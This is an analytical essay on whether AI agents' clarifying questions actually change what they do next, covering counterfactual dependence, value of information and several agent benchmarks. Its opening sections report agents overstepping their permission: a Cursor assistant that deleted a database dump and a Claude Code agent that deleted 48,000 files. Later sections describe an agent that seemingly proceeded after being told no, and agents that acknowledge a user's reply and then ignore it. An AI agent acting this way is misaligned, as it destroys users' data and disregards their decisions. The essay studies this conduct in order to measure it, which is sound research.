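# Do AI agents' clarifying questions change what they do next?

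## What it means for an answer to matter

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. It runs commands, edits files, fills in web forms or sends messages, often over many steps and without a person directing each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent Claude Code and its other services, defines agents in much the same way. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and their instructions leave things out. A task is underspecified when its instructions omit something the agent needs to do the task as the user intends. The agent can then guess or ask a clarifying question, which is a question meant to find out what the user wants or knows.

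Suppose a user whose disk is nearly full tells an agent to clear some space in a project folder. The folder holds unneeded temporary files and a large archive from a finished project, which the request does not mention. The agent asks whether to delete the archive, the user replies, and the agent carries on. The reply may not have affected what happened to the archive, though most people would assume it did. The agent might have done the same thing whichever way the user answered, and a record of this one conversation cannot rule that out.

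The stakes in the example are realistic. In the forum post *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that they had asked its AI assistant whether any changes were no longer needed and could be removed. The assistant treated the question as permission and deleted a 16-megabyte database dump. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Nobody can step in halfway at that speed, so anything the user says must take effect before the first deletion.

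Agents stop to consult people fairly often. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed Claude Code turns and had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic warned that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. These counts don't measure whether people's replies changed what the agent did next.

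To test whether an answer changes what an agent does next, a researcher has to run the same conversation many times while controlling what the user says, which is hard to do with people. Experimenters often use a second language model as a simulated user, which holds the missing information and answers the agent's questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, the simulated user for one set of tasks answers only the one point the agent asked about, in under 20 words, never reveals a computed figure, and pushes back on vague requests for more details. These rules stop an agent from getting all the information with one catch-all question, but they also make the simulated user more disciplined than many real users. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and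 colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators on whether to accept an agent's answer, and the two agreed in 72 of 89 cases.

### Counterfactual dependence

An agent's behaviour depends counterfactually on an answer if the agent would have behaved differently had the user answered differently, all else being equal. For the archive, the size of the dependence is a difference between two probabilities:

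$$D = P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{“delete it”}) - P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{“keep it”})$$

A language model's words and actions are partly random, so two runs can diverge even when the user says the same thing. A difference between runs with different answers is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between runs with the same answer.

Suppose a researcher runs the archive conversation 20 times with each reply. The agent deletes the archive in 18 runs after "delete it" and in 3 runs after "keep it". Two batches of 20 runs with the same reply differ by 2 deletions. The gap of 15 between the two replies is much larger, so the reply changed what the agent did. A different agent deletes the archive in 12 runs after "delete it" and in 11 after "keep it". That gap of 1 is smaller than the difference between the two batches with identical replies, so the experiment gives no sign that this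 agent's behaviour depends on the answer.

Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. With deletion rates near one half, chance alone typically makes two batches of 20 differ by about 3 runs. A rough 95% confidence interval for the second agent's 5-point difference runs from −26 to +36 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the researcher would need about 1,500 runs per reply. Small experiments can detect an agent that follows its user's replies closely, but they are poor at establishing that an agent ignores them completely.

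The result also depends on what the researcher counts as behaviour. An agent's wording nearly always changes with the reply, but it may acknowledge the instruction to keep the archive, apologise for asking, and still delete it. Its next action can also change without affecting the end state. For example, it might list the archive's contents before deleting it. The user with the full disk cares about whether the archive still exists at the end.

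A question is decorative if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. The wording alone doesn't show whether a question is decorative. For example, "Should I delete the archive?" is a real question from the agent with 18 and 3 deletions, but looks decorative from the agent with 12 and 11.

People can easily conclude more from a single conversation than it supports. The developer bretonium (2026) posted an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether to implement something and was told no. Many commenters thought the agent had ignored its user, but one suspected that earlier instructions had told it to go ahead without asking permission. The post is a good reason to run the experiment, but it records only one run after one answer. Repeated runs are needed to measure how often a "no" fails to stop the agent and what effect earlier instructions have.

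### Value of information

Whether an answer *should* change the agent's behaviour is a separate matter, and decision theory has an old tool for it. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. If $y$ stands for a possible answer, $a$ for an action and $U$ for how good the result is, then

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

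The sum is the average result of choosing the best action after each answer, and the last term is the result of choosing the best action without asking.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants an archive deleted. Deleting an unwanted archive scores 1 point, keeping any archive scores 0, and deleting one the user needed scores −10. Deleting without asking then has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so an agent that cannot ask should keep the archive and score 0. With a truthful answer, the agent can delete the archive in the 70% of cases where the user wants that and keep it otherwise, for an expected score of 0.7. The question is therefore worth 0.7 points, minus any penalty for interrupting the user.

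Now give the user a backup, so that a wrong deletion costs only 0.5. Deleting straight away scores 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, the answer still raises the score to 0.7, and the question is worth just 0.15. If restoring the archive cost nothing at all, the question would be worth nothing. The agent is exactly as unsure about the user's wishes in all three versions. Only the price of a mistake has changed. (The calculation does need probabilities; without them a planner can fall back on minimax regret, a rule for limiting the worst-case loss.)

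Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, made early use of the idea to rank clarifying questions. Their material came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and one of their examples is a user who wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu the person has is sensible. Asking for the make of the wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether the person runs one exact version with one exact kernel is too narrow, because a "no" would reveal so little. For a post $p$ and a candidate question $q$, they scored the question as

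$$\text{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_a P(a \mid p, q)\, U(p + a)$$

where $a$ is now a possible answer and $U(p+a)$ estimates how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. The formula has no term for the result without asking, but that result is the same for every candidate question about a given post, so the ranking comes out the same. Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both parts from 77,097 posts with their questions and answers. They also had ten technical experts pick the best of ten candidate questions for each post in a test set. Agreement on the single best question was low (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though it rose to 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. Even people who know the subject often see several reasonable things to ask.

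Rao and Daumé's score does not depend on what the person or program does after reading the answer. In general, value of information describes the task, assuming someone will use the answer well, while dependence describes the agent. The table applies the first scoring of the archive example, in which a wrong deletion loses 10 points, to five agents whose user always answers truthfully.

| Agent | Deletes after "delete it" | Deletes after "keep it" | Difference (points) | Expected score |
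|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always does as the user replies | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0.70 |
| 18 and 3 runs of 20 | 90% | 15% | 75 | 0.18 |
| Never deletes the archive | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 12 and 11 runs of 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 | −1.23 |
| 3 and 18 runs of 20 | 15% | 90% | −75 | −2.60 |

The question is worth 0.7 points in every row. The agent with 18 and 3 deletions, which looked responsive, gains only about a quarter of that because its occasional wrong deletions lose so many points. The agent in the last row depends on the answer just as strongly but does the opposite of what the user wants. The agent that never touches the archive doesn't depend on the answer at all, yet it scores higher than the agent that deletes more or less at random.

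Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the general result behind the third row. If an agent chooses the best action under its updated beliefs, a truthful answer cannot lower its expected score (leaving aside any drawbacks of asking), and raises it only when different answers make different actions best. If the agent would take the same action whatever it learned, the expected gain is zero, because that action's expected scores after each possible answer average out to its expected score before asking. The guarantee that an answer cannot lower the expected score assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and anticipates the answers with the right probabilities, and a language model may do neither.

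A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being worth much. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of their method on ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. With the largest question budget, the version that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked about 9 questions per conversation and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness. The version that aimed for value of information asked only 5.6 and scored slightly higher, at 0.553.

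### Three failures

Some questions fail because no answer to them could matter. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, states that an answer cannot have positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. Differences between answers matter only if they lead to different outcomes. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition by treating two ways of spelling out an ambiguous question as equivalent whenever both lead to the same answer. By the same reasoning, "keep it for the auditors" and "keep it for sentimental reasons" are equivalent replies to an agent asking whether to delete an archive, since both tell it not to.

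Questions with little to gain appear to be common. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personas, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about no requirement. Some of the 53% were presumably worthwhile checks on the agent's reading of the request, so the share of pointless questions is between 23% and 76%. An agent that asks a pointless question should not have asked it, but is right to act the same way whatever the reply, so a low dependence score indicates a problem only when the answer should have mattered.

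A second kind of failure is an answer that should matter but goes unused, as with the agent that deleted the archive in 12 and 11 runs. The obvious explanation is that the agent ignored the answer, but an agent may also be unable to act on it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film could ask which one the user means, be told "1967", and still be able to offer only Johansson, which an observer could not distinguish from ignoring the reply.

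An answer can also change behaviour for the worse. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asks which year the user means. All four simulated users reply 2025 or 2026, although the website has data only for 2024, and all four runs fail. With the original request and no question, the agent passes. The four failed runs would still pass a dependence test, because the agent used the wrong answers it was given. Across the benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the rest. Part of that gap may reflect harder tasks, since agents ask more questions on those.

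### Confirmation and consent

An answer can also leave behaviour unchanged for a good reason. Suppose the agent leans towards keeping the archive, asks anyway, hears "keep it" and keeps it, just as it would have done without asking. The question was still not decorative, because the agent would have deleted the archive if the user had given the other reply. Whether a question is decorative depends on what the agent would do after each possible answer, and the user gives only one of those answers in any one conversation. If an agent's first guess is right nine times out of ten, users will confirm its plan in nine conversations out of ten, and an evaluator who gave credit only for changes of plan would give it no credit in those nine.

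Asking for consent is the extreme case. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers, separates clarifying questions from requests for permission to use a tool, such as one that deletes files. Users nearly always grant permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of the approval prompts they see. Such a prompt can still be valuable. If 93% replaces 70% in the archive example, deleting without asking scores 0.93 − 0.70 = 0.23, and a truthful answer raises that to 0.93. The question is still worth 0.7 points, all from the 7% of cases in which the user says no. The real value is probably lower because, as Anthropic also observes, people who approve constantly stop looking closely at what they approve, and a habitual "yes" is weak evidence of what they want.

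An agent can have reasons to ask for consent other than gaining information. Tang, Cao and colleagues keep a record of the user's permissions separate from the agent's beliefs. Only a verified act by the user, such as granting or withdrawing consent, changes that record. While permission is unknown, the agent may ask questions but may not act on the outside world, however sure it is of the user's wishes. On this view, even an expected "yes" makes a difference, because it changes what the agent is allowed to do. Tang and colleagues add that a question can have value as politeness or for the relationship with the user, which no measure of later behaviour would detect.

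The standard for dependence is stricter when an agent asks for consent. After a "no", the agent should not take the action in any run. The agent that deleted the archive in 3 of 20 runs after being told "keep it" can't be trusted with the archive, even though its behavior depends strongly on the answer.

### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether an answer matters, and they measure different things.

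- Withholding the answer means that the agent gets no reply, or no chance to ask, and has to proceed anyway. The comparison with normal runs measures what the exchange as a whole contributes, to behaviour and to the score. It cannot separate the content of the reply from the fact of getting one, and it registers no change when the reply would have confirmed the agent's plan. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an unplanned version from July 2026: Claude Code asked which approach the developer preferred, got no reply within 60 seconds, picked one itself and started work. (Anthropic changed the default the same month, and the question now waits unless the user opts into a timeout.) A run like that reveals the agent's default choice.

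- Masking keeps the user's turn in the conversation but hides the answer or replaces it with a placeholder. Because the agent has asked and had a response in both conditions, any difference comes down to the content, a comparison that the training method InfoPO turns into a reward. The weakness is that a placeholder is a strange thing for a user to write, and the agent may react to the strangeness. Masking also shares the blind spot for answers that confirm the plan.

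- Swapping replaces the answer with a different one the user could have given, which measures counterfactual dependence directly. The 18 and 3 deletions in the archive example came from a swap. It works even when the real answer confirmed the agent's plan. The researcher has to decide whether the correct outcome changes along with the answer, since otherwise an agent that faithfully follows the swapped reply will look as if it had failed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) applies a related comparison to statements in the user's request, with matched tasks in which the user's claim is true, false or absent.

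- Giving the answer at the start, the full-information condition, puts every needed fact into the request so that the agent has nothing to ask. It shows how well the agent can do once it knows what the user wants. If the agent does well here but ignores the same fact as a reply, it is neglecting the conversation. If it does badly here too, better questions will not rescue it.

The full-information condition also gives an upper limit on how much any question could have helped. On the ambiguous factual questions that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used, models that answered immediately scored between about 0.50 and 0.56, while models that saw the reference answer first and paraphrased it scored only 0.62 to 0.63. This control is more generous than the usual one because it reveals the finished answer and not just the user's intention, so a clarifying question on that benchmark could have raised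 the score by perhaps 0.1 at most. Copying the reference answer word for word scored 0.995. This suggests that much of the remaining shortfall comes from how the scoring treats rewording, which no reply from the user could change.

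## Removing details from a task and letting the agent ask for them

Most experiments on clarifying questions begin with a task that agents can already do from a complete description. Researchers remove details from the description, give those details to a simulated user, and compare how often the agent succeeds when it can ask for them, when it can't, and when it has the complete description. The original task comes with its own check, such as a set of software tests, so nobody has to judge whether a question was good.

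*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes details from software repair tasks and lets an agent ask for them. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes the tests for that issue. Human annotators had already excluded issues that lacked necessary information, so the original text can serve as the complete description.

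### Three versions of 500 issues

The language model GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each issue, following instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent could not solve it. Half of the summaries kept 3% or less of the named items in the original issues. One summary describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 while a similar method works, but leaves out the failing method's name.

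Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it received the full original issue plus hints from the developers' discussion and could not ask questions. In the second, it received only the summary, with no warning that anything was missing. In the third, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which had the original issue, the hints and a list of the files that needed editing. The simulated user answered from that material or said it did not have the information. In the byte-input case, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing, and the user named `Header.fromstring`.

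The prompt said that the user was withholding helpful details and required the agent to start by asking questions, in at most three exchanges. Without such an instruction, the models hardly ever asked.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem than the summaries used in their experiment. They did not test agents on the real issues because nobody had written complete versions for comparison. The experiment therefore measures how well agents recover when much of the needed information is missing and a reply can add a lot.

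### How much of the loss the questions recover

The table gives approximate success rates for five of the six models.

| Model and release | Summary, no questions | Summary, with questions | Full text | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | at least 35% | 62% | 69% | at most 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | at least 23% | 40% | 50% | at most 63% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) | at least 16% | 28% | 35% | at most 63% |
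| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | above 4.6% | 7.3% | 12% | at most 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 2.8% to 4.3% | 4.9% | 9% | 13% to 33% |

The sixth, Qwen 3 Coder (2025), resolved about 55% of the issues when it could ask questions and at least 32% when it couldn't. Even the newest of these models is well over a year old, so the success rates themselves are a poor guide to how well agents perform in late 2026.

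The share of the loss recovered is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{ask}} - S_{\text{short}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{short}}}$$

where $S_{\text{short}}$ is the success rate with the summary alone, $S_{\text{ask}}$ the rate with the summary and questions, and $S_{\text{full}}$ the rate with the full text. $R$ is 0 if asking gains nothing and 1 if it makes up the whole loss.

The entries in the first and last columns are limits. No model gained more than 74% relative to its score without questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 40% with questions, so it must have resolved at least 40 / 1.74 = 23% without them. At that lower limit, removing the details lowered its score by 50 − 23 = 27 points, and asking questions recovered 40 − 23 = 17 of them, or 63%. A higher score without questions would make the recovered share smaller.

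Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a headline figure of up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5. They describe it in one place as 80% of the performance with the full text and in another as 80% of the performance gap. Only the first description fits the other numbers. The difference matters because an agent can reach 80% of its full-text performance while ignoring everything the user tells it. For example, an agent that resolved 40% of issues with the summary alone, 40% after asking and 50% with the full text would reach 80% of its full-text performance but close none of the gap.

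For every model, both the gain from asking and the remaining shortfall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 was expensive to run without the missing details, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on only 100 of the 500 issues in that condition, which makes its estimate less precise than the others. The model explored the code at length and tried several solutions, which is a way to make up for missing information without asking.

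The score without questions may also be too high for some models. The issues are public, so a model trained on them could reproduce the fix from memory. Qwen 3 Coder solved one issue about two-digit years in dates largely by recalling internet standards and correctly assuming what the user wanted. When a model can supply the missing fact itself, removing that fact lowers the score less, which leaves less room for questions to raise it.

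### Noticing, asking and using

If agents are required to ask questions, we can't tell whether they would have noticed the missing details on their own. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents either the full issue or a version with details removed, and recording whether they asked a question within the first three turns. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly in favour of asking. Claude Sonnet 4 told the two versions apart with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%. No other model did notably well. Qwen 3 Coder skipped its chances to ask so often that the main experiment needed a special first phase in which it could only ask questions.

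The researchers judged the questions by how much new information the replies contained. For one measure, they converted texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and computed the distance between the summary alone and the summary with the replies added. The distance was smallest for Llama, at 0.101, and ranged from 0.135 to 0.142 for DeepSeek-V2, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. GPT-4o also rated the replies for new detail, and the replies to Llama scored lowest, at 3.58 out of 5 compared with about 4 for the rest. Llama asked only 2.6 questions per issue, and some were generic, such as asking about known workarounds when the user had none to offer.

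DeepSeek-V2 obtained more new information than any of the three, yet it resolved only 7% of the issues. Much of this is due to weak programming, since it resolved only 12% even with the full issue text. But it also reached only 59% of its own full-text performance, a smaller fraction than the Claude models, which reached up to 80% (Sonnet 3.5). Getting information from a user and using it to fix the code are evidently different skills, and measuring the information in the user's replies can't show whether an agent fails to use it.

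The closest thing to direct evidence of how agents use answers comes from the list of files to change, which some agents asked for and others didn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of the issues for which it had obtained file locations and 38% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder resolved 52% with locations and 55% without them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues read Qwen's runs and found that it would get a location from the user, then search the code anyway and find the same place. They concluded that it acknowledged the user's input but didn't easily change what it did.

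Those runs are better evidence than the percentages. Qwen obtained file locations for fewer than 100 issues, and a difference of 3 points in a group that size could easily be chance. The agents also chose when to ask, and they may have asked about different sorts of issue. File locations are unusual answers too, because an agent can find them in the code, whereas it can't search a repository to find out whether the user wants an old archive kept. An agent that ignores a file location wastes time but may still repair the code correctly.

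### From recovered performance to dependence

If the replies had no influence, a gain from asking would have to come from another difference between the conditions. *Ambig-SWE* has several other differences that could produce such a gain.

The effect of the file list is the easiest to check. The user had the list in the condition with questions, but the agent given the full text did not, so the full text isn't a true upper limit. The list made little difference for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which obtained file locations in only 9% of runs. If those runs had done no better than the rest, its overall score would have fallen by about 2 points. DeepSeek-V2's entire gain came from runs in which the user named the files. Without file locations, it resolved 4.6% of the issues, fewer than it did in the condition without questions.

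The prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation because it included a warning that details were missing. An agent with that warning might explore more carefully or distrust its first guess even if the user never replied. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it could not. (The limit was 100 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder and 30 for the older models.) Some of the extra steps were questions, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the replies from the effect of working longer.

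A fourth condition would settle most of this. The agent would get the same prompt and ask the same questions, but the simulated user would answer each one by saying it doesn't have that information. This would mask the answers without the odd placeholder that masking usually introduces, since the simulated user already gives that reply in ordinary runs.

Even without that control, the most likely explanation for the Claude models' gains is that they used at least some of what they learned. The summaries had lost nearly every specific name, and a reply such as `Header.fromstring` shows where the fault is. A warning alone probably wouldn't have helped as much. If Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate really rose from 23% to 40%, the exchange turned failure into success on at least 17 of every 100 issues, and on more if it also turned some successes into failures.

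That reasoning gives a minimum for the average effect of a whole conversation. The agents asked roughly four questions per issue, and one answer may have produced the entire effect while the others changed nothing. A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have followed every answer and still written faulty code.

Changing only the user's answer to a question would isolate its effect on what the agent does next, but this is awkward with bug reports. A bug usually has one correct fix, so a different answer about which method fails would be false, and a good agent that tests the claim should reject it. Requests that leave a real choice to the user work better, such as whether to keep compatibility with an old version or which of two file formats to produce. Researchers could then write separate tests for each answer.

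### Missing goals and missing rules

Summarising an issue removes many kinds of information at once. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them. It uses 48 adapted practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, with six incomplete versions of each. Every version either omits or makes ambiguous one kind of information: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do).

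In one task, the agent has to report the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it has to produce a suitable summary, and in the version with a missing goal, it gets the file's name but no instruction about what to produce. The original instructions for a sales-report task identify the authoritative data source. The first altered version only mentions the available sources, and the next omits the guidance entirely. In a scheduling task, the version with a missing constraint omits a ban on accessing certain material.

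Huang and colleagues ran five models from 2026 in four harnesses (the software around a model that assembles its context and runs its tools). They made three attempts at every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. They counted a run as complete if it produced the required result, compliant if it broke none of the original task's rules, even those the agent had never seen, and successful if it was both complete and compliant.

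| What the request lacks | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Estimated gain from answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 |
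| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 |

The estimated gains average about 15 points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints. They are estimates because agents that asked questions got no reply. Those runs still counted, so completion rates for unclear goals are low partly because some agents sensibly stopped and waited.

To estimate what answers would have done, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent had asked for anything and replaced its result with the average result of the same model, in the same harness, on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question kept their own results:

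$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the success rate on the complete task. The estimated gain is the average of $J^{\text{clar}} - J$, which equals the average of $C(F - J)$.

Suppose an agent asks what to produce from the file, gets no reply and fails. If the same agent succeeds in two of three runs when the request is complete, the formula raises its score from 0 to 0.67. An agent that guesses wrong without asking keeps a score of 0.

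The method therefore assumes, rather than tests, that clarifying questions change what agents do next. It credits any agent that asks a question with learning every missing detail, including those it did not ask about, and with using them as well as if they had been in the original request. It also ignores when the agent asks, so an agent that opens a forbidden file and only then asks about the rules gets the same credit as one that asked first. Huang and colleagues state the main assumptions, and chose the method so that differences between simulated users would not distort their comparison of systems. Their figures show how much agents could gain from the questions they already ask if the answers were complete and the agents used them fully.

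The agents in *Ambig-SWE* fell short of that. In the five cases with a known ratio, they reached between 54% and 89% of their full-text performance after asking. If the agents in *AM-Bench* did the same, and every run that asked about a missing goal would otherwise have failed, the 24-point gain would shrink to between about 13 and 21 points. This is only a rough indication of how much the assumption matters, because the tasks and models are different.

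The gain for constraints is tiny because agents seldom asked about them, not because agents disregard rules they are given. When the request included the rules, 98.7% of runs complied. No run succeeded when a constraint was missing, so the estimated gain is the asking rate multiplied by the success rate on the complete tasks. A gain of 3.2 points and a success rate of 76.5% imply that agents asked in about 4% of runs. If they had asked every time, the same formula would give a success rate of 76.5%.

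Agents fail to ask about rules because the work looks normal when a prohibition is missing, whereas a missing deliverable soon becomes obvious. Agents completed slightly more tasks without the constraint (77.5%) than with it (77.0%), but every run completed without it broke a rule the user had in mind. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, which seems right, since agents are least likely to ask about these.

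Without answers, agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous (12.5% against 25.0%). With estimated answers, they did better when it was missing (36.6% against 31.6%). Noticeability also helps explain this reversal, because an ambiguous request gives the agent something plausible to work on, so it is more inclined to carry on with its own interpretation.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness, the software the model runs in, than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, NullClaw's observed success was 2.3 points below that of the Codex harness, but its estimated success with answers was 6.4 points above.

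### Longer work, with real replies

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent decide whether to ask questions, which a simulated user answers. The paper is concerned with workflows of dozens to hundreds of steps, where each question interrupts a person's other work. Its method removes detail from a fully described task, then runs experiments to check whether that detail mattered.

A language model first picks out the pieces of information in a request. It scores each for how badly the task would suffer without it and for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is

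$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Each detail's score is the product of how vital it is and how hard it is to guess, which resembles the value of information. A vital detail scores 1 if it is impossible to guess and 0 if the agent can easily work it out.

Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, Pu and colleagues class the missing detail as critical to the outcome. If they sometimes succeed and the end results vary, the task is classed as divergent, and if they reliably succeed with the same end result, it is benign. Some deletions produce a different task that is still clear. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" can become "Find me all users", and an agent that returns everyone has no reason to ask. Another language model flags such cases so that the researchers can remove them. Running trials is an unusually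 careful way to determine whether a reply *should* matter, but the results hold for the agents tested, and a stronger agent might guess details that they could not.

The collection contains 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. One of these, MCP-Atlas, tests whether agents can choose and use suitable tools. The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

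| Model | Full text | One detail removed: no questions → questions | Loss recovered | Two details removed: no questions → questions | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 → 73.7 | 33% | 38.7 → 80.6 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 → 71.1 | 42% | 43.5 → 72.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 → 68.4 | 43% | 40.3 → 77.4 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 → 76.3 | 75% | 35.5 → 67.7 | 63% |
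| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 → 63.2 | 26% | 38.7 → 66.1 | 50% |

Every model scored higher when it could ask questions, but none matched its score with the full task text. With questions available, four of the five did better when two details were missing than when one was. The two sets contain different tasks, and the first is small. The percentages correspond to 38 tasks with one detail removed and 62 with two, so Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 13 points on the first set is five tasks. The pattern is still consistent with larger gaps being easier to notice. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder on agents than deleting it, because the phrase led them to make wrong assumptions confidently.

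The recovered shares probably understate what the replies contributed. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts, which is why those three models have perfect scores on the full text. Some of those successes were lucky, so the models would score below 100 on new attempts even with nothing removed, and the real loss from removing details is smaller than the table shows. Selection could also make the shares overstate the replies' contribution, since the researchers chose half of the tasks because agents had failed them without the missing detail, and some agents might succeed on a new attempt without asking anything.

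Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts also overstates how well the agents perform, because someone who hands over a long task normally wants it to work the first time.

Because asking was optional, a shortfall may mean that the agent never asked. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. Scale Labs, which publishes the group's summary of the work, suggests that a gap in the instructions can also cause a shortfall by setting off later failures once the agent has begun. For example, an agent that asks at step 60 may get a good answer but already have 59 steps of work built on a wrong guess.

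In a long task, an agent can also forget an answer it has already received. The harness controls what stays in the model's context as the conversation grows, and an instruction from an early exchange can drop out or be buried under pages of tool output. Huang and colleagues advise harness developers to keep the user's requirements available throughout. Success rates alone don't show whether the agent forgot an answer or never used it. To find out, a researcher could repeat the user's reply just before the step it concerns. If success rises, the agent was able to use the answer but had forgotten it.

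Newer models still do worse when details are missing. *HiL Bench* applies the same three conditions to agents that include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and describes agents that lack information as carrying on without raising an error, hedging or asking for help. Scale Labs extended that work to the widely used coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and used stronger instructions to try to make them ask questions. Codex asked 4.2 more questions per attempt, but Claude Code asked only 0.9 more and still solved just 12% of the tasks within three attempts. Even after careful tuning, all the agents did substantially worse than when they had every fact at the start.

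### A second agent to notice the gaps

If agents mostly fail by not noticing that something is missing, it may help to have a separate agent check for missing details. *Ask or Assume?* describes a system in which one agent decides whether the instructions are incomplete and another writes the code. On a version of SWE-Bench Verified with details removed, the system resolved 69.4% of the issues using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent using the same model.

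An 8.2-point gain on 500 issues means 41 more repairs, a worthwhile improvement from reorganising the work without changing the model. It is also good evidence that programming ability was not the only thing limiting the single agent.

The comparison does not show which part of the process improved. The system with several agents may ask about more of the issues that need clarification, ask better questions, or pass on the user's answers in a form that the coding agent can follow more easily. Some of the gain could also come from having more than one agent consider the problem, which might help even if the user had nothing useful to add. Only an improvement in how the coding agent handles replies would mean that its behaviour depended more on what the user said.

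Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the single agent the questions and answers that the larger system had collected, then letting it write the code alone. If it also reached about 69%, the larger system's advantage would lie in obtaining the information. If it stayed near 61%, the single agent would be using the same answers less effectively.

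## Planning tasks in which only some missing facts matter

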